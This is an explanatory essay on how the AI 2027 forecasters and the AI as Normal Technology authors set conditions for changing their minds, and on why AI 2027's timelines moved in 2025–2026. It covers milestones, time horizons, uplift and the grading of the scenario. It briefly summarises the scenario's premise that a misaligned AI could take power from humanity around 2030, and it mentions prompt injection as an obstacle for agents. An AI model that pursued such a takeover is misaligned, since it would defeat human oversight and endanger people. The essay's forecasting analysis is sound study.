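# What AI 2027 and normal-technology authors said would change their minds, and why their forecasts moved in 2025–2026

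## The two positions and how to tell why a forecast moved

AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, published twelve days apart in April 2025, give two accounts of the future of artificial intelligence (AI). AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI overtakes people at almost all mental work within about three years and may then take power from them. AI as Normal Technology is an essay whose authors expect AI to change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. The AI 2027 authors have since changed their dates several times, moving them later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, while the normal-technology authors have defended their thesis through twenty months of new evidence. A date can change because of something that happened in the world, or because the authors fixed a formula or changed a definition, in which case the change is much weaker evidence about AI.

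### The scenario and the essay

The stated goal of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was predictive accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario. Among his coauthors, Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, turned the material into a readable story. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

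Alexander outlined the plot in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research, AI passes the human level around the middle of the year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The United States and China race each other and cut corners on safety, and a misaligned AI could move against humanity as early as 2030. Lifland said in AXRP's podcast episode *50* (2026) that the group chose what it thought most likely on the large questions, then deliberately filled in details it considered improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the exact goals that the AIs acquire in the story. An error in one of these details is therefore weak evidence against the scenario as a whole.

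Recursive self-improvement (RSI) drives the plot. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, a mathematical model released in December 2025, whether this loop speeds up depends largely on whether AI's "research taste" improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Research taste is the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. If it improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. With Lifland's estimates, taste alone produced this acceleration in 38% of simulations, and in the median case each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. An explosion is therefore a serious possibility in the model but not a certainty, although growing supplies of computing power can also drive progress there.

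*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) describes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as a professor and a PhD candidate in computer science at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) class AI with electricity and the internet, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, an incoherent idea. Their argument depends on how long a capability takes to have effects. Narayanan's slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide that process into four stages: methods such as large language models, products such as an AI code editor, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation, which includes the changes in organisations and laws that a technology needs before it brings benefits. The last two stages make up diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life.

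Each stage has its own speed limit, and RSI directly affects only the systems' technical design. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in September 2025 that better design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates the difference with AlphaZero and Waymo. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of training against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have been in development for about twenty years because every stage had to go through painstaking field trials.

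Much of the dispute is about how far AI research can advance without data from the real world. AI 2027's model includes a shortage of computing power for experiments, but an AI company can ease that shortage with money and cleverness. Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind constraints that only contact with the world can loosen. In November 2025, they and three of the AI 2027 authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They wrote that automated AI research could bring an explosion of rapid gains, or could be held back by a lack of real-world data, among other things. They defined "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, faster and cheaper, and both groups accept that its deployment within a decade would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build it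 in a laboratory by making models larger. They think it would take a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace.

### Milestones and measures

The AI Futures Project forecasts when separate milestones will arrive, because "AGI" means different things to different people. The table lists the three most important milestones in the order they are forecast to arrive. The right-hand column gives the stricter definitions that the group's model uses.

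| Milestone | Plain meaning | Definition in the AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Working alone, with 5% of the company's computing power, it matches the company's present human coders working without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | It qualifies as an AC and, with 1% of the computing power, has the research taste of a staff as skilled as the company's top researcher |
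| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |

The group uses TED-AI as its working definition of AGI. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is more capable still, with a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional. The original scenario used a different coding milestone, the "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company would be if every coder matched its best one, worked 30 times as fast and existed in 30 copies. AC requires less efficiency, so a superhuman-coder date from April 2025 and an AC date from 2026 refer to slightly different milestones.

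To put dates on these milestones, forecasters need a measure they can extrapolate. The most common is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An 80% horizon of one hour means that the AI succeeds about four times in five at tasks that take a person an hour. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August.

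The AI Futures Model originally extended this trend, with corrections, until it reached the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. Nobody knows what that horizon is, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They came to prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of the people using it. An engineer who uses AI to finish two days' work in one has an uplift of 2. Because an uplift of 1 means no effect, they track how fast the excess over 1 doubles. A rise from 1.25 to 1.5 is one doubling, and so is a rise from 2 to 3.

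AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress as a whole. Making staff faster does not speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power, which faster staff do not supply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an acceleration of 1.7 as a much bigger effect than an uplift of 1.7.

### Which date is the forecast?

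The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is 50% likely to have happened. The mode is the single most likely year. The two can be years apart when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. For example, if a forecaster gives 10% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later decades, the mode is 2027 but the median is the middle of 2029.

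The year in the title of AI 2027 is a mode, the single most likely year. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. Alexander told readers at the time to think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported the gap as a change of mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected this mistake in January 2026.

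A model's raw output also differs from what its makers believe. They adjust the output for what they think the model leaves out and call the result their "all-things-considered" forecast. In April 2025, Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while one version of the model gave December 2028. A fair comparison over time keeps the person, milestone and statistic the same, and does not compare a model's output at one date with its author's belief at another.

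### When evidence should move a view

An observer might give the fast view a 30% chance of being right and the slow view 70% (all the figures here are invented). A particular sign is 60% likely to appear if the fast view is right and 20% likely if the slow view is right. Before the sign appears, the chance that it will appear and the fast view is right is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The same chance for the slow view is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. If the sign does appear, the probability that the fast view is right rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%. Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, here three to one, so a rarer sign with likelihoods of 6% and 2% would move the observer just as far.

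If the sign hasn't appeared by the time it was due, the same calculation lowers the probability of the fast view to about 18%. Greenblatt's post gives a real example. He had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but that did not happen.

A sign that is equally likely under both views leaves the observer at 30%, even if it is a striking result on a famous benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because they differ over how much the scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about product launches. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, they wrote that a weak release should not make readers more confident in their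 thesis and a breakthrough should not make them less confident, since the thesis predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. This is consistent, but it means that support for the thesis has to come from other observations, above all of how people and firms actually use AI.

Medians can also move without any new measurement. Suppose a forecaster put a 10% chance on an event happening in 2026, and the year ends without it. The new median splits the remaining 90% in half, so it falls at the old 55th percentile (10 + 45). If the forecaster had put 5% on each year around the old median, the median moves one year later. At 10% a year, it moves six months later.

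In this example, the forecaster has learned only that one year has been ruled out, so the relative odds of the remaining years haven't changed. The size of the effect is realistic, since at the end of 2025 Kokotajlo gave about a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026. A quiet year is therefore enough to explain a forecast slipping by a few months, but not by several years.

### Five reasons for a revision, and a test

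The simplest reason to revise a forecast is a new measurement. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said METR's report was the biggest reason for their November revision.

A parameter change alters one input to a forecasting model but not the model itself. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut responded to a real development, but no measurement determined its size. General impressions tend to enter forecasts through parameter changes like this one.

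A forecast can move because forecasters change the formulas in their model. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, and the group attributed the shift more to the rebuild than to new data. Among other fixes, the new model accounted for diminishing returns to software research, which the old one had left out.

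A forecast can move because the question changed, even if the forecaster's beliefs stayed the same. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* from August 2026 specifies that its dates now assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, and admits that this had not been clear before. A forecaster who had been allowing for regulation would give an earlier date because of that clarification alone.

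Deference means changing a forecast because of someone else's view. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly because he respected Lifland and Greenblatt's judgement. Deference can be sensible, but when forecasters defer to one another, their agreement is less informative than it looks, because the same evidence may be counted twice.

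Most revisions mix these reasons. The April 2026 update combined results from newly tested models, a parameter that Kokotajlo changed, and a little weight for company researchers who expected automation soon. One test of whether a revision responds to evidence is whether the forecasters named the evidence beforehand, whether it then appeared, and whether the forecast moved in the direction and by roughly the amount it implied. Naming the evidence beforehand matters because almost any year of AI news includes some support for both later and earlier dates. A revision can fail this test and still be right. For example, a forecaster may find a bug, which teaches them about their forecasting model rather than about AI.

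How far a forecast should have moved is the hardest part to check. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would favour shorter timelines and growth of twofold or less would favour longer ones. This test gives the direction of the change but not the number of months. A published model can allow a more precise check because it assigns a probability to an observation in advance. For example, even the most aggressive of the group's August 2026 forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. Narayanan and Kapoor described what they saw as the median outcome and did not try to quantify probabilities, so one can check the direction of a change in their forecast but hardly its size.

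## What the AI 2027 authors said would move them, and how they score their scenario

Between April 2025 and August 2026, the AI 2027 authors described many observations that would change their forecasts. Some of these conditions include a number that anyone can check later, while others name a kind of evidence without specifying how much would be needed. The authors also follow a general rule of estimating how fast the real world is moving through the scenario and shifting its remaining dates to match.

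### Conditions with a number

The earliest conditions are the scenario's own dated predictions. The main ones, which Lifland gave on AXRP, are that in early 2026 AI makes AI software progress 1.5 times as fast as people would manage alone, and that in early 2027 it comes close to automating coding completely. The authors trust later parts of the scenario much less. They explain in AI Futures Project's *About Us* that their tabletop exercise starts in April 2027 because nothing after that feels close to a robust prediction.

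They also offered critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing their minds enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. The $250 offer covers any kind of evidence, but only the authors can say whether their minds have changed.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism*, from spring 2025, gives the terms of the group's first two bets. Diego Basch bet the group $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that by April 2028 AI 2027 would look less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kulveit pays the group $800 if AI 2027 proves at least as accurate and collects $100 if it does not, so the group should expect to profit if it thinks its chance of winning is above one in nine. Because both bets run into 2028,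 they were of little use for revising a forecast in 2025 or 2026. The group also complained that most of the bets people offered depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario with events through the end of 2025. It also lists what the AI Futures Project would watch during 2026, with the levels that AI 2027 implies for the end of that year. Annualised revenue here means the latest month's revenue times twelve.

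| Indicator | Level implied for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Uplift in AI software research | 1.9 |
| Leading AI company's annualised revenue | $55 billion |
| Leading AI company's valuation | $2.5 trillion |
| 80% time horizon in coding | About three working weeks (April 2025 model) or about a year (December 2025 model) |

The two time horizons, three working weeks (120 hours) and a working year (about 2,000 hours), differ by a factor of nearly 17, or about four doublings. If the horizon reaches three weeks at the end of 2026, AI will be exactly on the scenario's schedule under the older model but about 16 months late under the newer one. The 16-month figure assumes that the horizon doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026.

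The valuation figure is also uncertain. In a later discussion on Second Thoughts, Lifland read the scenario as valuing the leading company at $3 trillion in December 2026.

OpenAI's revenue could match the scenario almost perfectly without shifting Kokotajlo's views in either direction. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, so growth to $55 billion would be a 2.75-fold increase, which falls between the twofold and fourfold thresholds in his December 2025 revenue test.

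Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even with these indicators, it would be hard at the end of 2026 to be highly confident about whether takeoff (the rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence) would begin in 2027.

### Looser conditions

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project called METR's time-horizon trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation, despite its flaws. When a reader asked what would move the forecasts next, one of the authors replied that timelines should become much shorter if the trend were very obviously superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The project also mentioned coding revenue, if it seemed about to overtake the combined income of all software engineers, and uplift studies, which would be a better guide than time horizons if they showed a solid trend. The authors adopted uplift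 as their preferred measure in August, but they never said how quickly the doubling time would have to shrink or how many studies would make a trend solid.

The same reader had inferred that the forecasts were fairly sensitive to how impressive new models seemed and slightly sensitive to the opinions of people inside AI companies, and the author agreed with both inferences. Outsiders cannot check the first in advance, because nobody can predict how impressed Kokotajlo will be.

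The April update also explained why opinion inside AI companies counts as evidence. If no one there thought they could reach an Automated Coder (AC) by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to think it won't happen by then. The update concluded that because some researchers do expect it, their view must be some evidence that it will.

This is valid, but the two effects may differ in size. Suppose there is a 95% chance that at least one researcher would voice such optimism if AC were coming by 2029, and an 85% chance if it were not (both numbers are invented). Complete silence, with probabilities of 5% and 15%, would then divide the odds of AC by 2029 by three, while hearing an optimist would raise them by only about 12%. The "no one" condition is precise but almost impossible to meet, and the authors did not say what they would conclude if, for example, half of the optimists changed their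 minds.

External shocks could lengthen timelines too. In spring 2025, one reader wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The AI Futures Project replied that such shocks partly explain why its median was later than its mode. If a crash, a war and mass unrest each have an independent 30% chance, the most likely scenario contains none of them, but the chance of at least one is about 66% (1 − 0.7³).

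The group accepted an estimate that tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17%, but expected a delay of a few months at most. The computing power behind the largest AI models was growing about fourfold a year, so a 17% setback would take roughly six weeks to make up. They thought a full recession might matter more, but did not say how deep it would have to be.

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander also gives reasons for expecting later dates without setting thresholds. AI might be unable to keep learning on the job, or might improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where there is less training data. A worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 might also slow progress more than he expects. He considers the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his thinking.

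In the discussion on Second Thoughts, Lifland predicted that plenty of evidence would distinguish between the fast and slow views before strong AGI arrives, but that perhaps none of it would be obviously decisive. He worried that if the conditions for changing their minds were vague, people would not update in practice.

### The scoring rule

To use the scenario itself as evidence, a forecaster writes a detailed trajectory of the future, waits a while, and checks whether events are roughly following it or heading somewhere else entirely. If they are roughly following it, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving along it and stretches or shrinks the remaining dates accordingly. The method sets no limit on how far events may differ from the trajectory, so the forecaster has to judge what counts as roughly following it.

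The speed estimate is a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed AI 2027 depicted. AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, and its takeoff starts from full coding automation 21 months later, at the beginning of 2027. At 65% of the depicted pace, those 21 months become about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), and coding automation arrives in December 2027. At 75%, they become 28, and it arrives in August 2027.

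At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would also lengthen from about a year to about 18 months, so Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

However, they expected the pace to change because computing power for training and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly. To account for this, they set their mathematical model to reproduce the stretched dates without the slowdown, then turned the slowdown back on. This moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

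The answer also depends on the end point. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 35 months and end in March 2028, three months later than the December date.

Progress can score below 100% and still be faster than the authors expected, because their median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates. The scenario takes 23 months to reach the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. If each fell in the middle of the year, Kokotajlo expected it to take about 38 months and Lifland about 62. Those are about 60% and 37% of the scenario's pace. Progress at 65% was therefore slightly faster than Kokotajlo had expected and much faster than Lifland had.

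### The February 2026 grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress on the scenario's numerical predictions at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The separate results varied widely.

The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes problems taken from real software projects. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Participants in a survey on AI progress in 2025 also overestimated the score, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. Epoch AI, which analysed the survey, did not think that forecasters as a whole should revise their views much because of this.

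OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's did in the scenario. Lifland later estimated that valuation was growing at 44% of the scenario's pace, and that the average for revenue and valuation was 80%. If that is a simple average, revenue alone was at about 116%.

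Computing power was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of training run size. The authors' best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they stressed that companies reveal very little about this. They also judged that AI's speedup of AI software research was well behind pace.

The averaging method made a large difference. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so a plain average mostly reflects the area where the scenario did well. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within each category and then across categories. They argued that the main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of computing power produces, and that one can track capability directly. The scenario allows from April 2025 to January 2027 for coding automation, and applying the rule to that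 period with each average gives the following dates.

| Average | Pace | Coding automation |
|---|---|---|
| Across categories, lowest figure | 58% | April 2028 |
| Across categories, highest figure | 66% | December 2027 |
| Mean of the 15 predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| Median of the 15 predictions | 84% | May 2027 |

The dates differ by up to 11 months, although they come from the same data. The authors have a good reason for preferring categories, and it worked against their own scenario. But they explained the choice only when they published the results, so it cannot count as a test fixed in advance.

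They also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. As predicted, AI agents appeared in 2025 as personal assistants that few people used regularly, while coding agents spread quickly. The race was closer than in the scenario, with the leading American company zero to two months ahead of its rivals instead of three to nine. A reader pointed out that companies were releasing their best coding agents soon after building them, whereas in AI 2027 the leader keeps its best models to itself for longer. One of the authors agreed in the AI Futures Project's comments and said he had forgotten to mention it.

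These successes are weak evidence about when AI will automate research. The authors admitted that one long passage, on how companies train models to follow written principles, was already true when they published it. Narayanan and Kapoor would also have expected agents to be unreliable and struggle to win users, so that prediction barely helps distinguish the two views.

### The error in the time-horizon graph

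METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the scenario's pace by one comparison and 0.66 times by another. Applied to this indicator alone, the rule would put coding automation in December 2026 using the first figure and December 2027 using the second.

The lower score comes from a graph that the authors published alongside the scenario. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), they meant to draw a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 15% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.4 and the one after that 2.9. At that rate, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 ÷ 0.15, or about 27 months. But the code applied the 15% reduction to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. The resulting curve rose too steeply in 2025, but was close to the intended curve again at the start of 2027.

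Even without the bug, the curve would have been a simplified stand-in, not output from the authors' forecasting model. Lifland had meant to replace it with a real model trajectory but ran out of time before publication. The critic titotal, who received $500 from the group for finding errors in its work, objected to the stand-in well before the authors discovered the bug.

The score of 1.04 comes from comparing METR's data with a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, chosen from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. This comparison is fairer because it uses the model the authors actually built. Their December 2025 model would have given a score between the two scores.

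In spring 2025, Alexander and Kokotajlo pointed out that OpenAI's newest models fell on the graph's curve, and took this as modest support for the scenario. The same models would have been ahead of the forecasting model's central trajectory, so the bug did not at first make the authors' case look stronger.

### The dispute over the 17% score

A few months after *Is AI 2027 coming true?* appeared, Second Thoughts raised the most serious objection to its grading, arguing that the 65% average hides the component that matters most. The scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, and the authors estimated that this uplift was only 17% of the prediction. The 65% came mainly from things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world.

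Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025. When they wrote AI 2027, they thought the speedup was already noticeable, but METR then published a randomised trial in which experienced developers took longer over tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their original one for April of that year.

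In an example with invented numbers, a scenario starts with an uplift of 1.3 and predicts 1.6 by the end of the year, a rise of 0.3. Later evidence suggests that uplift actually began at 1.08 and reached 1.35. The rise is then 0.05 (17% of the predicted rise) when measured from the original starting point, but 0.27 (90%) when measured from the corrected one. Kokotajlo described the real situation as a line with a similar slope to the predicted one but lower throughout.

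The two readings give very different dates for coding automation. If uplift grows at the predicted rate from a lower start, it stays eight or nine months behind the scenario, and the date slips from January 2027 to about September or October 2027. If uplift grows at only 17% of the predicted rate, the wait lengthens from the scenario's 21 months to more than ten years, which puts the date around 2035.

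The authors' reply therefore disposes of the worst reading of the 17%. It doesn't show that the slope was right, because nobody can observe uplift directly and Lifland himself called the figure an educated guess. The evidence available in 2026 covered a huge range. Lifland and colleagues cited a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. They also cited an April survey of Anthropic's staff with an average of 4, which probably errs in the other direction. (Lifland's comment added some confusion by describing the pace as "17% slower" than predicted, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate that had barely moved from its original starting value.)

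Second Thoughts corrected its post after the exchange. Kokotajlo added that AI companies' revenue, which he considers closely related to real-world capability, had by then exceeded the scenario's. Lifland, relying on secondary markets, where investors trade existing shares, said valuations were about on trend, near the $1 trillion that AI 2027 depicts for April 2026. A reader who preferred the companies' official valuations put OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at less than half that.

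### The August 2026 grading

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their grading saying that progress now looked more like 75% of the scenario's pace. The following month, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which indicators are included and how they are averaged. Under the scoring rule, that range puts coding automation between March and October 2027.

Part of the rise from 65% to 75% may come from grading a different set of predictions. The authors dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, and began to grade uplift from public and internal models separately. Removing SWE-bench, one of the lowest scores in February, would tend to raise the average, while removing computing power, one of the highest, would tend to lower it. The rise is therefore not a clean measure of how much AI progress sped up between the two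 gradings.

The largest numerical error concerned public attention. The survey the authors had chosen showed no increase in concern about AI, although they felt people were talking about it much more than a year before. One reader trusted the survey over their impressions, and an author conceded that other people should do the same if they had nothing else to go on. The author also wondered whether public attention belonged in the calculation, since AI doesn't improve faster because more people worry about it. Leaving it out would have raised the calculated pace and brought the forecast dates forward.

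The authors thought the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up very well, but the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", did not. In the latter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes a great effort to acquire computing power. The authors are not China experts, but they thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. Leading American companies had also not reached the level of security in the scenario, which is meant to withstand criminal hacking groups and insiders. However, the prediction that China's best models would be about six months behind seemed basically right.

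The missed prediction about China doesn't affect the pace multiplier, which covers only numerical predictions. It matters more for the scenario's politics than for when AI automates coding.

In August, Kokotajlo gave the scoring rule little independent weight because his other methods already pointed to similar dates. The rule led him to move his AC forecast only one month earlier. At that point, uplift still scored far below most other indicators. Three months later, after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, Lifland and colleagues put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

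## What the normal-technology authors said would prove them wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor published no dated scenario that anyone could grade. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the AI 2027 authors often asked them what the world would look like in 2027. They answered that it would look much like 2025, and they declined to describe 2035 or 2045. Their conditions for changing their minds are scattered across several texts, and few include a number or a deadline.

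In April 2025, Asterisk published *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy. They looked for observations that would distinguish their views. Narayanan said that questions with clear yes-or-no answers tend to be very narrow, so he preferred to collect indicators for each worldview, gather data and use human judgement to decide which worldview fits better. His claim that the outside world limits the speed of AI development is too imprecise for a forecasting site, but he considered it testable. The drawback of his method is that each side can judge the fit in its own favour.

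In the November 2025 joint statement, Kapoor and colleagues gave the only condition under which the whole framework would fail. The table lists it with the others.

| Source and date | Observation | The authors' response |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Narayanan, April 2025 | A fairly general personal assistant works out of the box in 2025 or 2026 | "It would significantly change my evaluation" |
| Cotra and Narayanan, April 2025 | An agent is reliable enough for shopping or wedding planning, even if it is slow and expensive | "super convincing" |
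| Cotra and Narayanan, April 2025 | Skills learned in games transfer to open-ended tasks, or simulations become truly convincing | "very much a point against the speed limit thesis" |
| Cotra and Narayanan, April 2025 | Developers build a real-world skill purely or mostly in a laboratory | The "most convincing" kind of experiment |
| Cotra and Narayanan, April 2025 | AI companies rapidly give AI systems authority over broad areas of their work | It "would substantially change my views" |
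| Cotra and Narayanan, April 2025 | As AI improves, the balance in cybersecurity shifts towards attackers | It would convince Narayanan that some level of AI may be too dangerous to build without precautions |
| AI as Normal Technology, original essay, April 2025 | AI meaningfully outperforms trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests | The authors predicted that this would not happen |
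| AI as Normal Technology, newsletter, September 2025 | AI developers achieve RSI | "it is more likely that we're wrong" |
| Kapoor and colleagues, November 2025 | Companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade | The view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" |

### Assistants and reliable agents

Cotra worded the personal-assistant condition, and Narayanan agreed to it. She described an assistant that could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. He replied that when GPT-4 came out, everyone expected such agents within a week because they thought capability was the only obstacle. Developers had since run into unreliability, missing context, high costs and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. If they overcame all these problems within one or two years, "even for one application", he would want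 to understand how.

Those last words widen the condition and leave it unclear whether a good coding agent would count. In the same conversation, Narayanan separated tasks where errors do little harm, such as writing a research report, from real-world actions where they can do more, such as buying things. By that standard, a coding agent whose work a programmer checks would probably not qualify, while one that changes live systems unsupervised might.

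The absence of a great assistant would also give Narayanan and Kapoor little support, although its arrival would count against them. Cotra suspected that AI companies might not bother to build one yet, because the job would become much easier once AI had sped up AI research. Narayanan thought this unlikely, since he believes that much of the learning has to happen through deployment. Suppose the chance of such an assistant by the end of 2026 was 30% if the fast view is right and 5% if the slow view is right (both numbers are invented). An observer who gave the fast view a 30% chance would raise that to 72% if the assistant appeared, but lower it only to 24% if it did not.

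Cotra proposed a test that wouldn't depend on what companies want to build. A small team of engineers would make a slow agent that checked everything three times, regardless of cost. Narayanan agreed that such an agent would be evidence against his view, because he didn't expect cost to remain a significant barrier for long. At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents reliable. This is probably the most practical condition on the list, since an outside group could run the experiment before any company had a product to sell. But neither said how often the agent could fail and still count.

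### Learning without the real world

Narayanan thinks agents often have to learn by doing real tasks in real organisations, which takes time. Practice in games or simulations would remove that limit if the skills transferred. Cotra gave the example of an AI that practises on video games ten million times and then might need only 10,000 real examples, rather than ten million, to become a lawyer. Narayanan said he would be most convinced if developers produced a real-world skill in the laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client.

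Such a result would be hard to verify because outsiders don't know what companies trained their models on. A model that seems to have transferred a skill may have been trained on it. As a test, Narayanan suggested giving a model a phrasebook for a language that was not in its training data. Cotra had seen a paper in which researchers tried this, but the model did not become fluent, and the two agreed that the test should require fluency.

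Narayanan also plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model and always wins because he lets it go first. When he asks why he is so good at the game, a model may reply that he must be able to read robot minds, overlooking that they are taking turns in a chat rather than moving simultaneously. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised that he was choosing moves to counter its own, but still got confused about the turns. He guessed that better reasoning could not make up for such a poor understanding of context, and said experimental evidence to the contrary would shift his views. The test is easy to repeat, but a company could train a model to pass it.

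### Authority inside companies, and security

For the condition about authority, Cotra imagined having full access to AI companies' internal records and finding that AI systems were quickly reaching the level of team leaders, making procurement decisions and moving large sums of money. Narayanan called this really strong evidence, though he had said earlier in the conversation that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. The two statements are compatible if handing over authority counts as adoption, because it would show that organisations can change quickly. But AI companies are unusually eager adopters, so Narayanan could still argue that hospitals and courts will take much longer. Cotra also doubted that outsiders would ever see such records.

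The cybersecurity condition tests a different part of the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in May 2026 that their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, while the one about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. A lasting advantage for attackers would therefore damage Narayanan and Kapoor's case on safety but not their economic forecast.

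That advantage is hard to measure. Narayanan told Cotra he wanted regular contests like the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran that two-year competition between automated systems until 2016, and as far as he knew nobody had repeated it.

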